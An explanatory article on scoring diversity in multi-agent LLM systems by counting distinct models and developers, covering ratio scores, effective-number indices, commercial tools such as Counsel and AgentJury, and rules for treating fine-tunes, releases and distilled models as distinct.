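# Measuring diversity in multi-agent LLM systems by counting distinct models and developers

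## What are the models, developers and roles being counted?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. A multi-agent LLM system is software that divides a task into jobs, such as planning, writing code and reviewing it, and gives each job to an LLM. Part of the appeal is that the LLM in one job may catch mistakes made in another. This only works if the LLMs do not all make the same mistakes, which is hard to know in advance. An easy but rough way to estimate this is to count the distinct models used and the distinct organisations that trained them. The hope is that higher counts mean a smaller chance of all the LLMs failing at once.

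### Agents, roles and configurations

A bare LLM takes in text and returns text. Engineers make it an agent by adding ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back in, connects the model to tools and stores a memory of earlier steps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this software scaffolding. For example, an agent that processes invoices might read a document, output an instruction to look up the supplier, receive the result as new text, and continue. The paper reserves "agent" for systems that choose their own next step and calls a fixed chain of model calls a "workflow". The difference hardly matters for counting, because models also do jobs in a workflow.

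*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines each agent more formally as a triple (*b*, *p*, *τ*), where *b* is the base model, *p* is the system prompt (the standing instructions that describe the model's job) and *τ* is the set of tools it may use. Two agents can differ in any of the three, but a count of models reflects only differences in *b*.

A role is one job in the system, done by calling a model. A configuration lists the roles and the model assigned to each. Suppose a planner runs on Claude Opus 5.5, a coder on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a reviewer on GPT-5.5. That configuration has three roles, three models and two developers, because Anthropic trained both Claude models and OpenAI trained GPT-5.5. The model score is the number of distinct models divided by the number of roles, which is 3/3 here. The developer score is the number of distinct developers divided by the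 number of roles, which is 2/3.

A step that uses no model, such as a few lines of code that tally the votes of three agents, does not count as a role. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) makes this distinction and also treats repeated calls to the same role as one assignment, so one of its systems makes six model calls but has three roles to fill. In another of its designs, a selector picks the next role as the work proceeds and may use a role twice or skip it. The configuration of such a system lists the roles that could run, some of which may not have run.

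Most multi-agent systems run every role on the same base model, according to *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, and the members differ only in their prompts, tools and positions in the sequence. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, CAMEL, in which a single LLM plays both the user who gives instructions and the assistant who follows them.

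There are practical reasons to use one model for every role. Engineers can reuse one interface and one set of tools, and need not worry that one agent will be unable to follow another. They also avoid having to search over every pairing of model and role in addition to searching for good prompts. A single model can also reuse its KV cache, which stores intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. Different models cannot share this cache, so each new one has to process the common history from the beginning.

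*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* goes further and proves that one model working through all the prompts in a single conversation produces the same distribution of transcripts as a team of separate agents built on that model. The proof assumes that the tools behave deterministically, that the choice of the next agent depends only on the visible history, and that the model's outputs involve no randomness (or the same randomness in both cases). In experiments on seven benchmarks, including code, mathematics, question answering and planning, the single agent did about as well as the team. So a system that gives one model ten roles still contains only one model, though the roles may be a sensible way to organise work.

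Designers may mix models for reasons unrelated to catching errors, such as saving money. *Dr. MAS* (2026), which presents a method for training multi-agent systems, compares two versions of a search system with three roles. In the first, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B fills all three roles. In the second, it fills only the verifier role, and a smaller model from Meta, Llama-3.2-3B, does the searching and answering. Performance stayed nearly the same, while latency fell by 31.6% and the cost of model calls by 41.8%. The second version has two developers instead of one because it uses a smaller model to cut costs.

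(A warning about vocabulary: the literature calls mixed systems "heterogeneous", but Qi and colleagues also apply the word to agents that share a model and have different specialisms. A heterogeneous system in that sense can have a model count of one.)

### How several outputs become one

Members' errors matter only if they reach the final result, which depends on aggregation, the step that turns several outputs into one. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) surveys systems whose members exchange arguments and reports that 46.4% decide the result by majority vote, 13.4% use a judge that weighs the arguments, and 4.1% average the members' numerical outputs.

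The case for voting rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises it as the result that, under certain assumptions, a majority vote among independent voters improves accuracy on a two-way choice. If three models are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the questions, so voting roughly halves the error rate. If the three always err together, the vote is wrong on 20% of the questions, no better than a single model. A vote can also use only one model. In self-consistency, which *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* (2026) describes, the same model answers a question many times and the most common answer is chosen.

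A judge that picks one member's answer could in principle do better than a vote, because only one member has to be correct, as long as the judge recognises the correct answer. If every member is wrong, the judge has no correct answer to pick. The judge is usually another LLM, and therefore another role, but it doesn't have to be. For example, Smoothie, another method in *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts*, selects among outputs by statistically estimating how each relates to the unknown true answer.

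Debate adds rounds of revision. *ARLArena* (2026) describes a version in which an odd number of agents first answer independently. If more than half agree, the process stops. Otherwise, each agent receives the original task, the distinct answers from the previous round and the reasoning behind them, and either proposes a new answer or sides with an existing one. This repeats until a majority forms or the rounds run out. If most of the agents make the same mistake in the first round, the system accepts their wrong answer without any debate.

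Instead of choosing one output, a system can have a final model read them all and write a new one. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) prompts this model to "synthesize them into the best possible final answer". In Dataiku's *LLM Council*, a feature of a commercial data platform, members answer the question and criticise one another's answers, and a chairman uses the answers and criticisms to write the final response. Blending can combine the correct parts of different answers, but nobody checks the final model's own errors.

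The remaining arrangement is a pipeline, in which one role produces something and another checks it. In Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding assistant, the main agent can send its plan, code or tests to a critic, which lists problems but cannot edit files. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* explains that the critic deliberately runs on a different model from the main agent, so that a GPT model may review a Claude model's work. In May, GitHub (2026) added a Claude critic for GPT sessions.

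Microsoft sells both a pipeline and a parallel version in Researcher, the part of its Copilot product that writes research reports. In the Critique mode, a GPT model drafts the report and a Claude model reviews and improves it, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, by a Microsoft employee who posts as gauravanand (2026), reports that Critique scored higher than the single-model Researcher on accuracy, depth, presentation and citations in a test of 100 research tasks. That is encouraging, but Critique both adds a review stage and gives that stage to a second developer's model. A GPT model reviewing the GPT draft might have produced some or all of the same gain.

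In the other mode, Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report, and a judge model summarises where the two agree and differ. The user sees both reports and makes the final choice. Council has three roles, but gauravanand does not name the judge model, so an outsider cannot tell how many distinct models or developers fill them.

### Model, family, developer and host

Product pages often don't distinguish the model that fills a role from its model family or its developer. Claude Opus 5.5 is a model, a particular trained system that a program can call by name. It belongs to the Claude model family. A model family is a group of models that share a developer and usually an architecture or line of training. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists four current members of the Claude family: Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The developer is the organisation that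 trained the model, here Anthropic. One developer may have several families, as Google does with Gemini and Gemma.

The host is the company whose servers run the model. This is often the developer, but not always. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Claude Fable 5.1 through two services with confusingly similar descriptions, Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). AWS runs the models on Bedrock, while Anthropic runs them on Claude Platform on AWS and AWS handles only logins and billing (Anthropic, *Claude Platform on AWS*). The two services have different hosts, even though the model and developer are the same.

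Confusing a model's host with its developer can make the count of developers too high or too low. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could buy it through Anthropic, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). A company that bought it from all four would have four suppliers but only one developer. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS now hosts OpenAI's GPT models alongside Claude, so a system that makes every call through AWS may still use models from two developers.

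The files that record a configuration do not always settle the matter. *The Star Chamber*, a post on the blog of the software company Mozilla.ai, describes a tool that sends the same code to several models for review and ranks each complaint by how many of them raise it. Its sample settings file gives a "provider" for each model. The first two entries are "openai" and "anthropic", which are developers. The third is "gemini", which is a family; the developer is Google. A person reading the file will see this at once. A script that counts distinct entries gets the right total here, three, but would go wrong if another file listed "google" and "gemini" separately. (Even with clean records there are harder cases, such as successive versions of one model.)

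### What it means to fail together

A shared failure affects several members of a system at once through a common cause. Reid and colleagues list one version, which they call "monoculture collapse", among the main hazards of multi-agent systems, because agents built on similar models can be vulnerable to the same inputs. GitHub says it chooses a critic from another model family for this reason, and its documentation offers users "two independent perspectives on the same problem".

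Independence is a strong claim, and it has a precise meaning. Suppose that models A and B each answer the same 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong on a given question is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they should both be wrong on about 4 of the 100. Now suppose that they are in fact both wrong on 12. The error correlation measures how far this exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones:

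(0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5

The numerator is the observed rate of joint error minus the rate expected by chance. The denominator, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, is the numerator's largest possible value, which occurs when the two models miss exactly the same 20 questions.

| Out of 100 questions | Unrelated errors | Correlation 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Only A wrong | 16 | 8 | 0 |
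| Only B wrong | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Both right | 64 | 72 | 80 |

(If the models have different error rates *p* and *q*, the bottom line becomes the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*), and the top line subtracts *pq*. The result can also fall below zero, when two models are wrong together less often than chance would predict.)

Each model has the same accuracy in the third column as in the first, so accuracy figures alone don't show the difference. But the difference is large in a pipeline where A writes the answers and B reviews them. For simplicity, this example assumes that B catches an error whenever it would have answered that question correctly. If the two models' errors are unrelated, B catches 16 of A's 20 mistakes and misses 4. At a correlation of 0.5 it misses 12, and if the errors are identical it misses all 20. In real reviewing, spotting a mistake may be easier than avoiding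 one, but more correlated errors still let more mistakes through.

A positive correlation does not by itself show a common cause in the models, because two models with nothing in common in their training may both get hard questions wrong. The 12 joint errors are still a problem for anyone who relies on the system, whatever caused them.

Measuring the correlation between two models' errors requires running both on a large set of questions with known answers, ideally questions like those the system will face in use, and repeating the test whenever a model changes. Counting models and developers is easier because it only requires reading the system's configuration. The count is useful to the extent that it can substitute for the measurement in estimating how likely the system's members are to fail together.

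## How is a diversity score computed from the counts?

A configuration with *n* roles, *M* distinct models and *D* distinct developers has a model score of *M*/*n* and a developer score of *D*/*n*.

Take a software team with five roles:

| Role | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |
| Coder | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
| Tester | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
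| Reviewer | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI |
| Documentation writer | Gemini 4 Neon | Google |

Opus 5.5 appears twice, so there are four distinct models and the model score is 4/5 = 0.8. There are three distinct developers, so the developer score is 3/5 = 0.6. The developer score can never be higher than the model score, because each model has only one developer. If the planner also ran on Opus 5.5, the model score would drop to 0.6 and the developer score would stay at 0.6.

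For systems at risk of monoculture collapse, Reid and colleagues suggest a cruder check that needs no arithmetic: asking whether all the agents are instances of the same base model. For this team, the answer is no. It would also be no for a team with nine roles on Opus 5.5 and one on GPT-6.2 Astra, which is one reason to compute a score.

### Dividing by the number of roles

A model score of 1 means that every role has a different model, and a developer score of 1 means that every role has a different developer. The lowest possible developer score for *n* roles is 1/*n*, because any system has at least one developer. This minimum is 0.2 for five roles and 0.5 for two. A two-role system in which Opus 5.5 checks the work of Opus 5.5 gets 0.5, almost as much as the five-role team with three developers.

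This is easy to repair. Subtract the one developer that every system has from the count, and subtract one from the number of roles to match:

(*D* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

A system with a single developer now gets 0 however many roles it has, and a system with a different developer in every role still gets 1. The five-role team gets (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 for developers and (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75 for models. (With only one role the formula divides by zero, which is reasonable enough, since a single role has nothing to differ from.)

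The repair leaves a more awkward problem in place. Both versions fall when a designer adds roles without adding developers:

| System | Developer score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 roles, 1 developer | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 roles, 3 developers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 roles, 3 developers | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 10 roles, 3 developers | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 15 roles, 3 developers | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Sometimes the fall makes sense. If ten agents vote on the same question and their models come from only three developers, at least four of the voters must share a developer. But the designer of the five-role team could also split the tester's job in two, with one call to Opus 5.5 writing the tests and another interpreting the results. The developer score would then drop from 0.6 to 0.5, although the same models would be doing the same work as before.

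The ratio can also rise when a system gets worse. Microsoft's *Grader* documents a tool that has several LLM judges score an agent's work and then combines their scores. Its sample panel consists of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-mini, which gives a model score of 1.0 and a developer score of 0.67. When a judge crashes or returns an invalid answer, the software drops it and combines the remaining scores. If GPT-5.5-mini drops out, the developer score rises to 2/2 = 1.0, even though the panel has lost a judge. If Claude drops out instead, the developer score falls to 0.5, but the model score stays at 1.0. The panel fails only when every judge fails, so a single model could end up giving the verdict.

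The score also depends on what counts as a role in *n*. Comfy's *How we got four rival AI labs to fight over our code* describes a code-review system that sends each change to four models from four developers, two passes each, before a judge consolidates the results. Leaving the judge aside, the developer score is 4/4 = 1.0 if each reviewer is a role and 4/8 = 0.5 if each pass is a role. The definition used here counts repeated calls to the same role once, which gives 1.0. Either convention is defensible, but scores computed under different conventions can't be compared.

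### Allowing for how evenly the roles are spread

If three developers' models fill ten roles, the developer score is 0.3 whether the roles are split four, three and three or eight, one and one. In the second case, a weakness common to the models of the developer with eight roles could affect all eight.

The inverse Simpson index, which comes from ecology, distinguishes the two. First work out each developer's share of the roles. In the five-role team, Anthropic has 0.6, OpenAI 0.2 and Google 0.2. Then square the shares and add them:

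0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44

This sum is the Simpson index, the probability that two roles drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, have the same developer. Its reciprocal, 1/0.44 = 2.27, is the effective number of developers, meaning that the roles are as concentrated as they would be if 2.27 developers had equal shares. This number is useful for comparison, though it isn't a literal count of developers. The same steps for models give 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.28, and 1/0.28 = 3.57 effective models.

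For the ten-role systems, the effective number of developers is 2.94 with the even split and 1.52 with the lopsided one. The effective number equals the plain count of developers when all the shares are equal and falls towards 1 as one developer's share approaches 100%.

Economists use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl or Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to measure how concentrated a market is, with firms' market shares in place of shares of roles. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) applies it to a theoretical market in which platforms choose AI models and users choose platforms. With *N* platforms, the index ranges from 1/*N*, when users are evenly divided, to 1, when all of them are on one platform. A higher index means less diversity, so its reciprocal is more convenient to report for a team.

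Wei and colleagues also count the distinct models that the platforms have adopted, which they call support diversity. The two measures can disagree. If all *N* platforms adopt the same model and users divide evenly among them, the Herfindahl index is 1/*N*, the most diverse value possible, while the number of distinct models is 1, the least diverse. This happens because the index uses the shares of platforms, not of models. Someone scoring a team could make a similar mistake, so the roles have to be grouped by developer before the shares are squared. If each agent is treated as its own group, ten copies of one model produce an effective number of 10.

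Adding roles without adding developers always lowers the developer score, but it can raise or lower the effective number. Suppose the five-role team gains two roles. If both go to Anthropic, the effective number of developers drops from 2.27 to 1.81. If one goes to OpenAI and one to Google, it rises to 2.88. The developer score is 3/7 = 0.43 in both cases. Doubling every developer's roles halves the developer score and leaves the effective number unchanged.

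The inverse Simpson index belongs to a family of effective numbers that differ in how much weight they give to small shares. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, use another member, Hill-Shannon diversity, to measure how varied the factual claims in LLMs' answers are. They rejected a plain count of distinct claims because it leaves out how often each claim appears. They also rejected entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, because its logarithmic scale makes comparisons hard to interpret. Hill-Shannon diversity converts entropy back into an effective number:

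exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where the *p*'s are the shares. A value twice as large can then be read as twice the diversity. For the five-role team it comes to 2.59 developers and 3.79 models, a little higher than the inverse Simpson figures, because squaring gives more weight to the largest share. Wright and colleagues also had to correct for claims that their samples had missed. A configuration lists every role, so no such correction is needed here.

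*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) applies the same formula to a set of models, which is closer to the use proposed here. But the paper gives every model equal weight, so the formula reduces to the number of models.

Here are all the measures for the five-role team:

| Measure | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct count | 4 | 3 |
| Count divided by roles | 0.80 | 0.60 |
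| Rescaled to start at 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Effective number (inverse Simpson) | 3.57 | 2.27 |
| Effective number (Hill-Shannon) | 3.79 | 2.59 |

The plain count and the effective number seem the most useful pair to report. The count is hard to misread, and the effective number falls below the count when one developer holds most of the roles. Neither accounts for some roles mattering more than others. A reviewer who can veto a release counts the same as a writer who tidies the documentation. A designer could weight the shares by votes or by the number of calls, but would then have to justify the weights.

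The effective number of developers also differs from the effective number of votes, which depends on how correlated the members' errors are. It doesn't account for how similar two models are, though some indices from ecology can.

A diversity score also depends on which attributes of the agents the index is computed over. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) use a measure that they call Gini's index to sort LLM teams into high, medium and low diversity. They apply it to the personas in the prompts, which vary by gender, age, ethnicity and occupation. A team of seven copies of Llama could therefore rank as highly diverse on this measure while having a developer score of 1/7. Giving agents personas lowered the accuracy of teams without a leader by 1.35 percentage points on average, but this is not direct evidence about the effect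 of using different models.

### Scores and thresholds in existing software

Few systems compute diversity scores. According to *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), people still choose teams of models largely by rules of thumb, such as mixing model families.

*Same model, same blind spots*, an undated post from the software company behind Counsel, contains the clearest published use of the developer score. In Counsel, a committee of LLMs debates a decision and produces a recommendation. The post defines a "diversity score" as the number of distinct providers (meaning developers) divided by the number of roles. A five-role committee with one provider gets 0.20, and one with three gets 0.60. The software records the score with each debate, and the company suggests that it could also serve as a quality gate, a minimum that a committee must reach before anyone relies on its output.

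A gate that requires a minimum ratio of developers to roles has the weakness described above. If the minimum is 0.4, a five-role committee with two developers passes. If it adds a sixth role but no new developer, its ratio falls to 0.33 and it fails. A ten-role committee would need four developers to pass.

AgentJury, an open-source tool that asks several LLM judges whether an agent's work is good enough, also prints a diversity figure. In its example, a panel of two OpenAI judges and one Anthropic judge gets 67%. This matches both the developer score, 2/3, and the share of judge pairs with different developers, which is two of three. The tool's documentation does not give the formula, but the figure for another of its examples would distinguish between these two possibilities. That panel has two OpenAI judges and two Anthropic judges, so its developer score is 2/4 = 50%, while four of its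 six pairs, or 67%, have different developers.

If an AgentJury panel includes several providers, at least two of them must return a usable vote, regardless of the percentage, or the software reports that the jury is insufficient. According to the documentation, provider labels are only "proxies for diversity" and correlated mistakes can remain. The developer plans to weight juries by how often their members have disagreed.

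Other tools also set a minimum count, and the usual minimum is two:

- ai-jury, a separate code-review tool with a confusingly similar name, requires reviews from at least two vendors by default when its settings file names two or more. Otherwise the run ends with an error code.
- Workforce0's *AI Council* describes a planning system whose strictest mode requires answers from a set number of providers, by default two. Users can lower the number to one.
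- TuringWorks has a debate feature that also happens to be named Counsel. It recommends at least two different providers and describes a session with one as "useless for actual debate".

A minimum count doesn't change when someone adds a role, so it is a better gate than a ratio. The timing of the count also matters. TuringWorks checks how many providers the user has configured. ai-jury checks how many contributed a review, because a missing program or a failed call can leave a panel with a single vendor while its report looks the same as usual. ai-jury's method is safer, for the same reason that Microsoft's panel needs a score based on the surviving judges.

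All these gates apply to the system as a whole. Verification Design's *Cross-Family*, an entry in a catalogue of software design patterns, proposes a rule for pairs of models. Whenever one model checks another's output, the two must come from different families, and the result must record both identities. The five-role team satisfies this rule when GPT-6.2 Astra reviews the code that Opus 5.5 wrote. If the planner and reviewer swap models, Fable 5.2 reviews the code, which breaks the rule because one Claude model is now checking another, yet every count, ratio and effective number stays the same.

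### Counsel's test of its score

Counsel is also the only one of these projects to report an experiment comparing committees with different developer scores. The company wrote 150 decision scenarios, 30 each in strategic planning, technical architecture, resource allocation, risk assessment and market entry. It ran each scenario through four versions of a five-role committee. The roles were an Advocate, an Operator, a Skeptic, a Red Team (which attacks the proposal) and an Edge Case Hunter (which looks for unusual situations where the proposal would fail).

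Claude Sonnet filled all five roles in the first version, and GPT-4o filled them in the second. The two-developer version gave the Skeptic and Red Team roles to GPT-4o and the rest to Claude. The three-developer version was the same except that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro became the Edge Case Hunter. Debates lasted up to three rounds. Three raters scored the recommendations from 0 to 10 without knowing which committee had produced each one. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

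| Committee | Developer score | Mean robustness | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.20 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| All GPT | 0.20 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 9.1 |
| Two developers | 0.40 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| Three developers | 0.60 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 9.6 |

Robustness rose with the developer score, and results became more consistent. The standard deviation fell from about 2.0 for the single-developer committees to 1.1 for the three-developer one. The best recommendations hardly improved, but the worst improved a lot. Single-developer committees scored below 4.0 in 18% of debates, and the three-developer committee never did. Debates cost slightly more with three developers ($0.48 on average) than with one ($0.42), mainly because the mixed committees took longer to converge.

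This result is consistent with a second and third developer making up for the first one's failures. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since with 150 scenarios per committee the standard error of the difference between two means would be only about 0.15 to 0.2 points. The stronger reasons for caution are that Counsel has a commercial interest in the result and that the models are now old. Counsel sells committees of mixed models and invites customers to "Mix Your Models" on its product page.

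The larger problem is that Counsel tested only one mix of models at a diversity score of 0.40 and one at 0.60. Going from two developers to three meant replacing Claude with Gemini in one role. If Gemini 1.5 Pro was better than Claude Sonnet at finding edge cases, robustness would have risen even if the number of developers had no effect. Counsel included no all-Gemini committee for comparison. Testing several mixes at each score would help separate the effect of the number of developers from the effect of the choice of models.

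The step from one developer to two is more convincing, because both models also ran alone and the mixed committee beat both of them. Even so, the mixed committee may have won because Claude was the better Advocate and GPT-4o the better Skeptic. That would be a good reason to mix them, but it wouldn't show that their errors are independent. Counsel could examine this with its existing data, since the all-Claude and all-GPT committees handled the same 150 scenarios. If the two committees did badly on different scenarios, that would be direct evidence that their failures differ. The post reports no such comparison.

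Counsel reports the word overlap between the Advocate and the Skeptic, which was 0.74 for all-Claude and 0.71 for all-GPT, but 0.38 with two developers and 0.31 with three. Counsel takes a high overlap as a sign of "theatrical disagreement", in which the two sides reach opposite conclusions by the same reasoning. But models from different developers may simply tend to use different words, and Counsel acknowledges that two responses can express identical reasoning in different words.

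The experiment cannot show whether a second developer is better than a second model from the same developer. Each developer supplied only one model to the five roles, so the model score equalled the developer score in every committee. Separating the two effects would have required a committee that mixed two Claude models.

Every version also had a sixth role, a Synthesizer running on Claude Opus that wrote up the result, which Counsel leaves out of the score. Using the same Synthesizer throughout sensibly kept the quality of the write-up constant, but it means that the all-GPT committee actually used two developers. With the Synthesizer included, the all-GPT committee and the two-developer committee both score 2/6 = 0.33. Their mean robustness was 6.1 and 6.9, respectively.

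It is also uncertain which models ran. Each role has a fallback model for when the main one is unavailable. According to the post, the fallback always comes from the same provider, so that an outage cannot reduce the committee's diversity. But in the sample configuration printed just above that statement, the Advocate falls back from Claude to GPT-4o, the Skeptic from GPT-4o to Claude, and the Edge Case Hunter from Gemini to Claude. With those settings, a Gemini outage would reduce the committee from three developers to two and its score from 0.60 to 0.40. Counsel reports at least one fallback in 11 of 150 debates, which is too few to explain the main result. But if the sample reflects the real settings, a score computed from the planned configuration would be wrong for some of those debates.

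Counsel also tested whether it matters which developer's model plays which roles. In 75 of the two-developer debates, Claude took the constructive roles (Advocate and Operator) and GPT-4o took the critical ones (Skeptic and Red Team). In another 75, the roles were assigned at random. Mean robustness was 7.1 with the deliberate split and 6.6 with random assignment. Raters also gave the deliberate split 7.4 and random assignment 6.3 for how well the debates identified the crux, the point on which the decision depends. Both arrangements have a developer score of 0.40, so the score cannot account for these differences.

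The placement result also reduces the gain that can be credited to the third developer. The two-developer score of 6.9 in the main table appears to be the average of the two arrangements, 7.1 and 6.6, whereas the three-developer committee used only the deliberate split. When both committees use the deliberate split, adding Gemini raises robustness from 7.1 to 7.5. This 0.4-point gain is slightly smaller than the 0.5 points gained by placing the same two developers more carefully.

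## When do two models, or two developers, count as distinct?

Any diversity score needs a rule for deciding when two models are the same. There are several reasonable rules, and they can give very different numbers. Take a coding team with six roles:

| Role | Model |
|---|---|
| Planner | Kimi K2.5 |
| Coder | Composer 2 |
| Tester | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Reviewer | Qwen3.8-27B, compressed |
| Security checker | Qwen3.6-27B |
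| Documentation writer | Qwen3.8-Flash |

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, produced Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further. Alibaba trained the Qwen models. Qwen3.6-27B is the release before Qwen3.8-27B, at the same size, and Qwen3.8-Flash is a smaller relative. Each row of the next table merges everything that the row above it merges, and one thing more:

| What the rule treats as one model | Distinct models | Model score |
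|---|---|---|
| Identical entries only | 6 | 1.00 |
| Also compressed copies | 5 | 0.83 |
| Also successive releases | 4 | 0.67 |
| Also different sizes | 3 | 0.50 |
| Also fine-tunes of the same weights | 2 | 0.33 |

These numbers are all correct, but the count is supposed to indicate how likely the models are to fail together, so the rule should count models that probably share weaknesses as one.

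### Copies, releases and sizes

Product names don't reliably show whether two models are distinct. DeepSeek has sold the thinking and non-thinking modes of one model under two names, DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat. One name can also refer to different versions of a model over time. A program that requests "gpt-4o" from OpenAI may get one dated version this month and another after an update, even though its configuration stays the same.

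Compression is the easiest case. The usual method, quantisation, saves memory by storing each weight (one of the numbers that training adjusts) less precisely. The result is a slightly degraded copy of the original, so it makes sense to count the two as one model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that tools for identifying models from their text fail to notice when a quantised copy replaces the original.

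Successive releases are harder to classify, because a new version number may follow either a small update or a complete retraining. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from a test for catching a host that claims to serve Qwen3.8-27B but secretly answers some requests with another model. When 10% of 200 short answers came from the substitute, the test detected a DeepSeek model almost every time, Qwen3.8-Flash 83% of the time, and Qwen3.6-27B only 33% or 42% of the time, depending on the host. The previous release was therefore harder to distinguish from Qwen3.8-27B than the smaller current model was. That is a reason to merge neighbouring releases before merging sizes, although models that write alike don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

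### Fine-tunes and students

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually on a narrower set of examples. The new model starts with all of the old one's weights and can keep its flaws. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence from adversarial prompts, which attackers design to make a model misbehave. Those optimised on a base model work better on its fine-tunes than those optimised on unrelated models.

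A flaw in Kimi K2.5 may also appear in Composer 2, which is built on it, but a flaw that Cursor's training introduced will not appear in Kimi K2.5. Two fine-tunes of the same base can share the base's flaws without sharing the ones that each company added. A count of distinct models can't show this partial overlap because it treats any two models as either the same or different.

Distillation, a looser relationship, trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. The two may have entirely different weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a score, computed from the weights, that separates a model's fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from distilled models and independently trained ones. A rule based on weights would therefore count a student and its teacher as two models. But the student learned from the teacher's answers, presumably including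 some wrong ones, so a rule based on shared failures might count them as one.

A distilled model can be counted by its teacher or by its base model. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected models from academic researchers and tried various ways of combining them. Some of these methods do arithmetic on the weights, which usually requires a common architecture, so for those methods they distilled each of 32 contributed models into its own copy of Qwen-2.5-7B. The resulting models count as 32 distinct models by teacher but only one by base.

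Outsiders often can't tell whether distillation took place. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) calls the general problem "quite difficult" and solves an easier one, in which the investigator also has an earlier version of the suspected student. SCOUT, the method Jang, Kim and colleagues present in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), doesn't need the earlier version. It compares recurring sentence patterns in the student's text with those of candidate teachers. It consistently identified the teacher of publicly released models, even after further training, but in practice the candidates may have learned from one another, which makes the teacher harder to identify. For now, a rule that counts a student and its teacher as one model will work mainly where developers disclose the distillation.

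### Who counts as the developer?

If a developer is the organisation that trained a model, Composer 2 has two of them. It also has a separate host and, since August, a new owner:

| Question | Answer for Composer 2 |
|---|---|
| Who trained the base model? | Moonshot AI |
| Who trained it further? | Cursor |
| Who hosts the platform? | Fireworks AI |
| Who owns the company that released it? | SpaceX |

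Cursor did not mention Kimi when it announced Composer 2 in March 2026. It confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Dataconomy quotes Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger calling the omission "a miss". According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose Kimi K2.5 as its base after testing candidate models' coding knowledge and ability. It then continued pretraining the model on mostly code and finished with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on a large set of coding tasks. Moonshot confirmed the arrangement in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, adding that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI's platform.

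Cursor's Lee Robinson defended Composer 2's originality by saying that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from its base, Kimi. (This follows his post as Dataconomy quotes it. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity.) This is a fair argument against treating Composer 2 as Kimi under another name, but it doesn't show that only a quarter of Kimi's mistakes survived. Finding that out would require testing both models on the same questions.

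If developers are counted by owner, an acquisition can change the count. SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, on 14 August 2026, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. SpaceX bought the company to strengthen xAI, its AI business and the developer of the Grok models, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*. Under this rule, a team made up of Grok 4.5 and Anysphere's Composer 2 went from two developers to one on 14 August, although neither model changed that day.

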